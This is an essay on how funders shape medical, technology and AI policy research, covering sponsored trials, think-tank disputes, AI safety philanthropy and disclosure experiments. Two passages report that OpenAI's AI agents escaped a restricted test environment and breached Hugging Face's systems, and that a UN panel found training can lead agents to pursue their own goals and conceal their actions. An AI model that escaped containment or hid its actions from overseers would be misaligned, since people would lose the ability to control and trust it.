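In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues updated a review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. They collected 75 papers, most of which compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. The review gives its results as risk ratios, which here means the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

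| Feature of the study | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Sponsored studies per 100, if 50 per 100 of the others have it |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the treatment works | 1.27 (1.19 to 1.37) | about 64 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | about 69, but very uncertain |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 67 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | about 42 |

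The ratio for harms is too uncertain to support a conclusion either way. The last row is the most direct evidence of framing, because it compares each study's results with what its authors said about them.

Lundh and colleagues also checked the quality of the studies' methods. Sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks and did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). A reader relying on those checks would therefore have missed the difference in results. A company can get favourable results from well-run trials by testing its drug against a weak rival or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. It may also pay mainly for trials of drugs it has good reason to think will work, which would raise the ratio without any bias. So the 1.27 is an association, and bias may explain only part of it.

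These ratios don't transfer directly to policy papers. A drug trial tests whether one product works, and the sponsor usually sells that product. A report on AI regulation may have no measured outcome, and reviewers would struggle to agree on which conclusion favours a foundation that sells nothing. But policy papers lack the protections that trials have, such as public registration of the plan before the results are known. An author weighing ten kinds of evidence also has more freedom in how to frame the findings than one reporting a death rate, so funding could have a larger effect on policy work.

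Review articles are a closer comparison to think tank work because both involve interpreting other people's evidence. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. That gap is far larger than any in the Cochrane review, but tobacco is an extreme case because the industry spent decades looking for sympathetic scientists.

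### Technology companies and research

Technology companies fund much of the research on their own products and control much of the data. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue that this combination has already distorted the evidence. The lead author, Joe Bak-Coleman, also mapped the ties among AI evaluators.

One method the paper describes is industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers who already hold convenient views and does not interfere with their work. Suppose 50 researchers study how a social network's design spreads falsehoods, another 50 study how its users' habits spread them, and each publishes one paper a year. If the company pays for one extra paper from each of 30 researchers in the second group, 80 of that year's 130 papers will be about users. Nobody has changed their mind or written anything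 false, but a legislator who reads the literature will find that most of it is about users. The funded researchers will also have longer publication lists when they apply for jobs.

Something like this may have happened with misinformation research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on labels and other nudges that discourage people from sharing bad content. That research may be sound and useful, but it puts the responsibility on users. Research on a platform's ranking system might instead lead to regulation of the platform. The paper presents this as a pattern in what companies support, but doesn't estimate how the field would differ without their money.

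Its most concrete example of a double standard concerns statistics. Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, counted a benefit to users' wellbeing as significant if a result that strong had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance. Studies of possible harm to the 2020 election, done in collaboration with Meta, used a stricter test that corrected for the number of outcomes examined. In one of them, people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less. The probability was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it. The study reported no significant effect, though the result would have counted as significant under the 10% threshold used for wellbeing.

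The correction is good practice because a study that tests many outcomes will find some effects by chance. The complaint is about the difference between the two standards, and it would be stronger if the same people had chosen both. Comparing all of Meta's published studies would show whether the looser test is usually used for results favourable to the company.

Companies can interfere most easily with their own staff. Four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claims that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children using its virtual reality products and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect such data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also say that Google fired the AI researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract a paper about problems with large language models. Google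 has said she resigned.

Comparisons between technology companies and the tobacco industry recur throughout this literature. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla developed the comparison most fully in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020). They argue that large technology companies fund universities for the reasons cigarette makers did: to look responsible, to influence what universities do and which questions scientists ask, and to find sympathetic academics. They also looked up the careers of computer science professors at four leading North American universities. A large majority had at some point taken money or awards from big technology companies or worked for them, according to the summary in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

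That count measures professors' contact with industry but doesn't show whether it influenced their work. It treats an old job the same as a grant that pays for a whole laboratory today, and it doesn't compare the papers of professors with and without industry ties. Cigarettes also harm most long-term users, whereas AI has large benefits, and an honest researcher could easily write something positive about it. Professors also have practical reasons to work with companies, which have computers and data that universities can't afford. The comparison with tobacco is better as a guide to methods of influence than as evidence that computer scientists have been corrupted.

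Casper and colleagues describe a case from AI policy. In 2024 seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that strict regulation should rest on strong evidence of risk. The article did not mention that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded companies that future AI laws might affect, such as Databricks and Together.ai. A note added to the article in October 2024 disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name the companies.

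The authors should have listed these ties, since a legislator would probably want to know that a call for caution about regulation came partly from people who run AI companies. It is less clear whether the ties changed the article. Twelve of the authors were not on the list of undisclosed affiliations, and the article also called for incident reporting and a registry, which a company trying to avoid oversight would be unlikely to request. Casper and colleagues also have a position in this dispute, because they want governments to act sooner to collect evidence about AI risks. A draft history showing who wrote or softened which passages would be much better evidence of whether the ties affected the article's framing than the list of employers.

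### Google and New America

The best-known accusation of interference at a technology policy think tank involves Google. In June 2017 the European Commission fined the company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Barry Lynn, who ran the Open Markets team on monopolies at the think tank New America, published a statement praising the fine. Google, its former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Schmidt's family foundation had together given New America more than $21 million since 1999. Schmidt had chaired New America's board until 2016.

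That August, the *New York Times* reported that Schmidt had told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased. The statement disappeared from the website and was back within hours. A few days later, Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets had to leave. Lynn blamed Google and said it wanted to silence critics of its power.

Slaughter called the story false and said that Lynn had repeatedly broken the organisation's norms of openness and collegiality, and that the decision had nothing to do with the content of the team's work. Google also denied any part in it. But Slaughter had written to Lynn that his conduct was putting the whole institution at risk. In an earlier email about a conference critical of Google, Slaughter had warned him about endangering colleagues' funding.

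Both sides could be telling the truth as they saw it. A donor who has given millions can complain without making a threat, and the complaint can make a director less tolerant of a colleague's bad manners. The emails show that Slaughter was thinking about money, but not that Google asked for anyone's removal. Only a record of the conversations could settle that. Lynn's team became the independent Open Markets Institute, where it could continue to criticise Google. The public learned of the dispute only because Lynn was willing to show emails to a reporter. An analyst who hoped to work at another think tank might have left quietly.

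### What think-tank staff leave out

Self-censorship is difficult to study because the papers it prevents are never written. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas tried to study it in research on nuclear weapons policy in *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022). They looked at the funding of leading foreign policy think tanks and interviewed analysts and grant managers. Many of the think tanks took money from governments or companies with an interest in keeping nuclear weapons. Interviewees described avoiding some criticisms of funders. The study also describes a slower process in which people with unwelcome views aren't hired or don't stay.

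Interviews like these show that self-censorship happens, but not how often. People who feel strongly about it may be more likely to agree to an interview, and those who have adjusted completely may not notice that they are leaving anything out. Nuclear weapons policy is a useful comparison for AI policy because both fields are small, depend on few funders and deal with disasters that have not happened. The comparison is weaker for funders' motives, since most AI safety foundations, unlike arms manufacturers, have nothing to sell.

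There is no comparable study of AI policy groups, but funders have given them some reason to be careful about what they say publicly. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation in October 2026, it called the recipient's public statements "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". According to Manifund, the company that runs the fund's process says it does not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI.

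Few people would object to the rule on violence, but the rule on coarsening discussion is vaguer, and a grantee drafting a harsh article has to guess whether it breaks the rule. Many will be cautious if their salaries depend on the answer. To its credit, the fund announced both the rule and the withdrawal publicly, so other grantees at least know the risk exists.

Grantees' criticism of their funders is also hard to interpret. Jason Green-Lowe published the long attack on AI safety funders after the Center for AI Policy had run out of money and closed. That timing fits the theory that people speak freely once they have no funding left to lose, but the article was about the funders' rejections, so it could not have appeared much earlier.

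### Does one large funder narrow the field?

Coefficient Giving supplies well over half of the recorded money for AI safety, so its choices affect the whole field. Critics usually say this favours people who share its assumptions. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier criticism that AI safety's ties to effective altruism had produced ideological sameness and shut out other voices.

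A large funder can influence which topics get studied without hiding its preferences. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, Coefficient chose its causes by whether they were important, neglected and open to progress. The Chronicle adds that effective altruists tend to prefer saving lives to other kinds of social change, and that most don't think resisting authoritarianism or racism is the best use of charitable money. Those preferences are public and defensible, but a funder that holds them will pay for more studies of catastrophe than of discrimination. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for founders, automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI.

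Some researchers say that lack of funding limits the studies they can run. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17, mainly to learn why so few of them run studies with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of funding as a barrier at 2.3 on average, behind only lack of time at 2.6. One interviewee had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a major grant. Another said a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. A governance researcher said of a conference for both the safety and ethics communities that "the safety groups have money and presence".

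This is decent evidence that money affects which methods researchers use, but weak evidence about any particular funder. The survey recruited mostly from one conference, about 70% of its respondents were academics, and its questions were about research with people, not pressure from donors. Such studies would be expensive whoever paid for them. One interviewee who reviews grant applications had seen funders become more open to social research.

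The survey team also found a case of framing, though the pressure came from an academic adviser. A doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmark scores planned to include the social questions but make the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Grant applicants can do the same. Someone who wants to study chatbots in schools may present the project in the proposal as research on loss of human control. If the funder's language carries over into the published report, readers will misunderstand the study's purpose.

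Funders can reasonably answer part of the charge by saying that much of the work would not exist without them. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that building safeguards is a natural role for philanthropy because governments move more slowly and "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves".

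A recent investigation supports Berger. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a restricted test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers. Coefficient had given Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Without such grants, OpenAI might have had to pay the investigators itself or go without qualified ones.

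One funder can make a field both larger and narrower. If Coefficient doubled the number of people working on AI policy and nearly all the newcomers studied catastrophic risk, there would be more research overall, but other questions would get a smaller share of the attention. Some of the newcomers might have worked on those other questions if the better-paid jobs had been in those areas.

Public disagreement among grantees is some evidence against tight control by funders. Tamay Besiroglu, the associate director of Epoch AI who dealt with the FrontierMath dispute, left in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, which many AI safety funders want to happen slowly or not at all. Coefficient still renewed Epoch's grant in 2026. A funder that insisted on loyalty would have been more wary of an organisation whose senior staff left to speed up automation.

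Most of these disagreements, however, are about how fast AI will advance and what to do about it, among people who agree that very powerful AI may come soon and that work on it deserves a lot of funding. Stronger evidence would come from how funders treated grantees who concluded that the danger was small and said so at length, but nobody has published a list of grant renewals sorted by what the grantees concluded.

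### Donors' stakes in AI companies

A foundation's donors may own stakes in the companies that its grantees study. Several of the largest early donors to AI safety were also early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. FTX, whose founders funded the FTX Future Fund, invested $500 million in Anthropic. FTX's stake sold for $884 million in 2024, and the money went towards repaying its customers, according to Fortune (2025).

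Critics suspect that such donors will pay for research that favours Anthropic, for example by supporting safety rules that a rich company can afford and a small competitor can't. The incentive is real, but these donors also have a reason to oppose strict rules, which could delay Anthropic's products. Moskovitz has reduced his personal interest by moving Anthropic shares worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle, according to press reports in 2025. He can no longer spend that money on himself, but the amount available for charity still rises and falls with Anthropic's value as long as the nonprofit keeps the shares.

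Other ties are personal. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, after Open Philanthropy had agreed to give OpenAI $30 million. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Fortune reported in February 2025 that Anthropic had hired him. Selling or donating shares does not remove ties such as his marriage or his relationships with people he used to manage at Coefficient, who may still ask him for advice.

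"We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," Berger said in the Semafor interview, shortly before Anthropic went public. He is right about Coefficient's funding so far. The Next Web reports that Coefficient has directed about $7 billion since 2014, nearly all of it from the fortune Moskovitz made at Facebook. But that may change. Semafor calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it to be one of the two main channels for new money from AI, along with the OpenAI Foundation.

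That money could far exceed what the field has now. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Before the company went public, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledges at $37.8 billion, nearly four times Moskovitz's wealth. The founders may give much of it to causes unrelated to AI. But if Coefficient came to rely on them for its AI grants, its grantees would be studying the company that made their funders rich.

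The Next Web worries that a fall in AI share prices would cut the budget for scrutinising AI just when scrutiny was most needed. Austin Chen, who helps run Manifund, has a similar concern about today's donors. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), he suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to AI. One commenter on Chen's draft thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because slower progress in AI would also make the money less urgent. Even so, a think tank would still have to pay salaries during a crash, and one that thinks AI companies are overvalued would find it awkward to say so to donors who have invested in them.

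### Giving the shares away

Coefficient makes grants and also invests in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, in return for shares. In October 2026 it adopted a rule that, by default, it will immediately donate any new shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the aim is to keep Coefficient's AI policy work "credibly independent". Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give, won't keep the shares either. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no staff of its own and works closely with Coefficient.

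Suppose Coefficient invests $10 million in a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. If a new law then required every AI developer to buy such tools, the shares might become worth $100 million. Under the old arrangement, Coefficient would have gained from a law that its own grantees might have recommended, whereas under the new one the gain would pay for mosquito nets. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027.

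The separation is incomplete. Coefficient has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years and made its largest grant to it in August 2026. If the shares brought the charity $100 million, Coefficient could give it $100 million less in cash and spend the difference on something else. Coefficient could prevent this by promising not to reduce its other grants because of the shares. The rule is for future investments, so it doesn't settle what happens to shares that Moskovitz or other donors already own, and "by default" allows exceptions. Coefficient would still want a company it had backed to succeed, if only because a failure would look like bad judgement.

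The Astralis Foundation tries to limit donors' influence by taking no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments and political parties active in AI policy. It also says that no single donor dominates. A major AI company therefore can't punish Astralis by withholding a gift. But the rule about employees wouldn't exclude a donor who owns many Anthropic shares and has never worked there. Astralis also accepts no unsolicited applications, so its staff and donors still decide which questions get attention.

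Coefficient Giving tells its staff to refuse gifts from grantees where they politely can, disclose any gift worth more than $50, and get approval before accepting outside pay. These rules make it harder for applicants to win a grantmaker's goodwill with gifts or outside pay, though a small gift probably has less influence than ten years in the same circle of friends.

| Safeguard | What it closes or weakens | What it leaves open |
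|---|---|---|
| Firewall on content | Interference, if the grantee can enforce it | Selection; self-censorship before renewal |
| Naming funders and authors' employers | Concealment; readers can look for slanted framing | All four routes can continue in the open |
| Donating new shares | A profit motive in selection and framing | Donors' other shares, personal ties, shared beliefs |
| Refusing AI companies' money | Interference and self-censorship backed by a company's gifts | Donors who invest in AI; control of access to models |
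| Several independent donors | Self-censorship for fear of losing one of them | Selection, if the donors think alike |
| Limits on gifts to staff | Favours that could affect selection | Friendships, marriages and old jobs |

None of these rules removes selection, because funders have to choose what to fund, but funders could measure its effect. Coefficient or the Survival and Flourishing Fund could take the proposals that just missed approval, fund some of them by lottery, and ask outside readers to compare the resulting papers with those from the proposals it had chosen, without telling the readers which were which. A consistent difference in topics or conclusions would show what the funder's judgement had added or filtered out. Such a test might cost a few million dollars, which is little for a funder that expects to commit more than a billion this year.

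## Does knowing the funder change whether the work is believed?

Knowing who funded a study sometimes changes whether readers believe it. In the best-known experiment, American doctors trusted a drug trial less when they saw that a drug company had paid for it, however well designed the trial was. Two later experiments, in France and the Netherlands, found no clear effect. Nobody seems to have tested this in AI policy by showing readers the same report with different funders named. There have instead been political disputes in which reporters or opponents pointed out who paid for some work and argued that the public should distrust it.

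### Experiments with doctors

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 responded. Each read three summaries, for made-up drugs against high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, the researchers randomly varied whether the trial's methods were strong, middling or weak, and whether the summary named the funder as a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or nobody.

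The study gives its results as odds ratios. The last column below converts them into numbers of doctors, assuming 50 in 100 would have been willing to prescribe the drug before the change.

| Change to the summary | Odds ratio for willingness to prescribe | Willing doctors per 100, if 50 before |
|---|---|---|
| Weak methods instead of middling | 0.64 | about 39 |
| Strong methods instead of middling | 3.07 | about 75 |
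| Drug company named instead of no funder | 0.68 | about 40 |
| Drug company named instead of NIH | 0.52 | about 34 |

Naming a drug company as the funder made a trial less persuasive to doctors, by about as much as weakening its methods from middling to weak. Strong methods still mattered more than the funder. If the two effects simply combine, a strong trial funded by a drug company would have persuaded about 68 doctors in 100, compared with 50 for a middling trial with no funder named.

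Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that the doctors marked down good and poor studies to a similar degree. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), this worried the researchers, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funding. But the doctors could reasonably defend their response, because a reader can't tell from a summary whether the company left other trials unpublished or held back data. A reader who suspects either has grounds to doubt even a trial that looks perfect. It is harder to say how much doubt is justified. The Incidental Economist points out that examples of misconduct in industry trials don't show how much more common bias is there than elsewhere.

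The experiment may also have exaggerated the effect. According to NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), the doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying funding disclosure. People who know that are likely to look for the funder. According to NEJM Clinician, the company-funded version also gave the trial's lead author a financial tie, so the doctors were reacting to two disclosures at once.

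Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues avoided both problems in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014). They recruited 354 French general practitioners without telling them what the study was testing, and used summaries of 75 real industry-funded trials. Each doctor read one summary, which either disclosed nothing, named the funder, or named the funder and listed the authors' financial ties. The doctors then rated their confidence in the conclusion from 0 to 10. Naming the funder raised the average by 0.2 points compared with disclosing nothing, and adding the authors' ties lowered it by 0.4. Either difference could easily be due to chance. But the study was only large enough to detect a big effect reliably, and its results are compatible with full disclosure lowering confidence by as much as 1.3 points.

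In a Dutch experiment, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*) asked 395 psychiatrists to judge an invented antipsychotic drug trial with some deliberate flaws in its methods. They rated the trial's credibility at an average of 4.64 out of 10 when the summary said a company had paid for it, and 4.76 when the summary named no company. The trial's result mattered much more. The average rating was 5.10 when the new drug did no better than the standard one, and 4.29 when it did better.

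Yet when asked directly afterwards, the same psychiatrists strongly agreed that a drug company can influence a study's results (8.0 out of 10 on average). They apparently didn't apply this general suspicion to the trial they had rated. Their own ties to drug companies may have mattered more than the trial's. The 14 who had recently taken drug company money rated the trial 1.27 points more credible than the others did, but that group is too small to rely on and may have differed from the others in many ways.

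In these three experiments, disclosing company money lowered trust or left it about the same, compared with never telling readers who paid. But an organisation with political opponents often has to choose between disclosing a donor itself and having a reporter reveal the donor later, as happened with NBC and its Tarbell fellow. None of the experiments tested which of these does more damage.

### The public and government officials

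In a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of American adults said they would trust research findings less if an industry group had paid for the work. The Dutch results suggest that people who say this may not do it when they read an actual study.

John Besley and colleagues (2017) tested whether respectable partners can offset a company's involvement in research. They described a project on the health risks of genetically modified food or trans fats, and varied which combination of a university, a government agency, a charity and the food company Kellogg's was running it. When Kellogg's took part, 77% of participants had something negative to say about the partnership, compared with 28% when it did not. Adding other partners did little to help. Participants saw only the list of partners and no findings, which probably made the company's involvement matter more to them than it would in a finished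 report. Still, the result is discouraging for groups that hope to make AI companies' money respectable by mixing it with foundations' money.

Carey Doberstein (2017) gave policy analysts in the government of British Columbia summaries of research on subjects such as the minimum wage, and randomly switched the organisation named as the author. The analysts found the same text more credible when it was attributed to a university than to a think tank or an advocacy group. The experiment varied the author, not the funder, but it shows that professional readers of policy work also use the named organisation as a shortcut for judging credibility.

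### Politico on Horizon and RAND

The first big dispute over AI safety money in Washington began in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) summarised this as covert influence. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created in 2022", according to a Politico extract in The Living Library. Three senators who were working on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI, according to Politico as quoted in The New American.

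These ties were real, and few voters would have known about them. Critics inferred that the fellows would turn Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies immediately. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, accusing the AI industry of inserting its staff into Congress to write laws. But the fellows were paid by a foundation whose donors had some investments in AI, not by an AI company, which is an important difference.

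Horizon's supporters answer that Congress badly needs people who understand technology. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to encourage donations, stresses that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. This answers the suspicion that fellows will soon leave for jobs in industry, but not the worry about influence, because someone who stays in government has longer to exercise it.

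Scientific societies have also paid for congressional fellows since 1973, and each fellow works for a senator, who can ignore the advice. Blumenthal, for one, had just proposed licences for AI developers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that his office had been distracted from regulating them, though some critics think licensing would protect big companies from smaller rivals. Showing influence would require comparing the bills, amendments and hearings of offices that had fellows with those of similar offices that didn't.

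In December 2023 Politico reported on the RAND Corporation, a large research institute that advises the US government. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was prominent in effective altruism and had sat on Horizon's advisory board. According to the Washington Examiner, he told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". Days later, President Biden signed his executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their safety tests.

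The obvious inference from Matheny's remark is that a donor had bought a part in writing the order. RAND can reply that advising the government is its job and that more than half its funding comes from the federal government. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026), which is critical of RAND, cites the same figure. Matheny was also speaking to his own staff, to whom any chief executive might overstate the organisation's importance. In a report to Open Philanthropy, the same sentence would have counted as evidence that the grant had worked. Whether RAND's involvement was scandalous depends on whether its advice was good and whether the officials who took it knew who had paid for it.

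### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits for information that included who funded them. The company suspected that Elon Musk, who was suing it, might be behind some of the criticism. It could point to the $10 million Musk had given for AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute in 2015. It could also point to a brief opposing OpenAI's restructuring plan, which Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI safety laws, had filed in the lawsuit.

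Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether it was working with Musk. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, replied that Musk had nothing to do with the group. He added that OpenAI's subpoena also demanded Encode's private communications about a California AI safety bill. Joshua Achiam, who then led an OpenAI team concerned with the company's mission, said publicly that the episode didn't seem great.

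A question about Musk's money was relevant to his lawsuit, but a demand for letters about state legislation is much harder to justify on those grounds. A group can decline to answer a reporter, but it has to obey a subpoena or pay lawyers to resist it. The expense is a far greater burden for a group with a few employees than for OpenAI. Donors who value their privacy may give elsewhere next time, even if they have no connection to Musk.

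### The investigations of September 2026

Three outlets with very different politics published attacks of this kind within nine days in September 2026. On 17 September, the conservative Washington Examiner published Crozier's (2026) *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, which reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. The best-documented ties of this sort are Jaan Tallinn's and Dustin Moskovitz's early investments in Anthropic.

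The word "allies" can cover an investor, a former employee or someone who just agrees with Anthropic about regulation, and only the investor gains when the share price rises. The headline's inference that the groups are not really independent also requires some evidence that their warnings favour Anthropic. In one prominent case the evidence points the other way, since METR has criticised Anthropic's own risk reports in its reviews. The Tarbell Center had answered an earlier Washington Examiner story by pointing to its firewall.

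Four days later the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, attacked METR as part of a new class of supposedly neutral experts. It based this partly on METR's work with RAND and partly on the claim that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders. Opinions about immigration have no bearing on whether METR measured an AI model correctly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, treats someone as having a conflict of interest if they could gain directly and materially from what a report says (IPCC, 2024). It does not treat a sincerely held view as a conflict, though it does try to balance people with different views when it selects authors.

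The third attack targeted the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published in the left-leaning Byline Times on 25 September, that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts.

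Some panel members' ties are easy to confirm. The UN's *Panel Members* lists Yoshua Bengio, one of the two chairs, as co-president of LawZero. LawZero is a nonprofit for AI safety research whose first donors included Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Another member, Joëlle Barral, has a more direct tie as a senior research director at Google DeepMind, according to The Stack. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee because of the expert's reported links to a state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

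The panel's brief of 21 September, on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, showed no sign that these ties had made the panel lenient towards OpenAI. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief found that OpenAI's case showed neglect of basic cybersecurity, and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. Those findings would have been unwelcome to OpenAI's investors, but they might have pleased a donor who worries about losing control of AI, so the brief doesn't rule out influence in that direction.

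In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had published a more careful criticism of the panel, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They noted that the panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and publishes no declarations of its members' interests. They wrote that this was "not evidence of capture". They asked for itemised declarations, a standing committee that could make members step aside from particular decisions, and pooled funding that no single government controls. They also wanted the panel to publish its disagreements so that readers could see the arguments and rely less on trusting the people who made them.

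The gaps partly reflect how governments created the panel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the governments couldn't agree on detailed principles and left its rules of procedure undefined, whereas the climate panel has a plenary of governments that decides such rules.

The critics in July had ties too, which they disclosed. Dignum had belonged to the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received grants from Omidyar. Neither tie affects the argument, because anyone can check the panel's report and see that the amounts are missing.

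### One argument, many users

Critics on the left and the right make the same argument in nearly the same words. On the day Politico's first report appeared, the left-wing show TYT (2023) presented it as a story about billionaires buying influence over Congress. The right-wing Daily Caller News Foundation retold the story but described the billionaires as left-wing. Both versions argue that audiences should distrust what an organisation says because a donor with an interest pays it.

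Critics disagree about what the donor wants. Those Politico quoted in 2023 feared that Open Philanthropy's money would protect AI companies from regulation. Two years later, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" that was trying to impose too much regulation (Fortune, 2025). Both complaints concern much the same network of donors and grantees. If the same ties can support opposite conclusions, readers can't tell from the ties alone which way the work leans.

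Funding totals have the same weakness. *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the right-wing Bull Moose Project, describes a network of donors centred on Moskovitz and stresses that his side's political donations go to Democrats. According to the New York Post, the network has spent $5.9 billion and has another $37.8 billion in public pledges, so about 86% of the money in the report's title had not been spent. The pledged sum equals Transformer's estimate of what Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away, not necessarily for work on AI. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the Post's story deceptive. The Post had quoted the head of Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to a political fund that AI investors and executives finance, so a reader who distrusts work because of its funding would also have to distrust the criticism in the Post's story.

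A campaign with a suspicious origin can still have real support. Humans First campaigns among Trump supporters for government approval of powerful AI models, and people from effective altruism helped to start it. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that some of Trump's allies therefore suspect it of being "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign. But more than 60 people loyal to Trump, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter, and they may have done so because they agreed with it.

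A financial tie to a funder is a good reason to check a claim, for instance by looking at which studies a report leaves out or whether its recommendations would benefit a donor, but it doesn't justify rejecting the claim unread. Medical evidence suggests that rejecting every favourable sponsored result would discard far more sound results than biased ones. Where 50 in 100 independent studies favour a treatment, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones do. Even if bias explained the whole gap, roughly 50 of those 64 results would have been favourable without the sponsor.

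Most readers can't check a report's analysis themselves, though. A legislator with ten minutes for a report on chip exports can't rerun its analysis, and may be right to give less weight to a report from an interested source. How much less should depend on how strong the source's interest is. A company's report on its own product should get less weight than a report from a think tank that received 2% of its budget from the company.

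### Rating think tanks on openness

To apply a discount like that, readers need to know who gave how much. In 2014 Transparify, a nonprofit initiative, began rating think tanks based only on what they published about their funding. A think tank gets five stars if it lists all its donors with exact amounts and the projects they paid for, and four if it groups donors by amount into several fairly narrow bands. One that names its donors but gives little or no financial information gets two stars, and one that publishes nothing useful gets none. The first round covered 169 think tanks in 47 countries, and only about one in eight got four stars or more.

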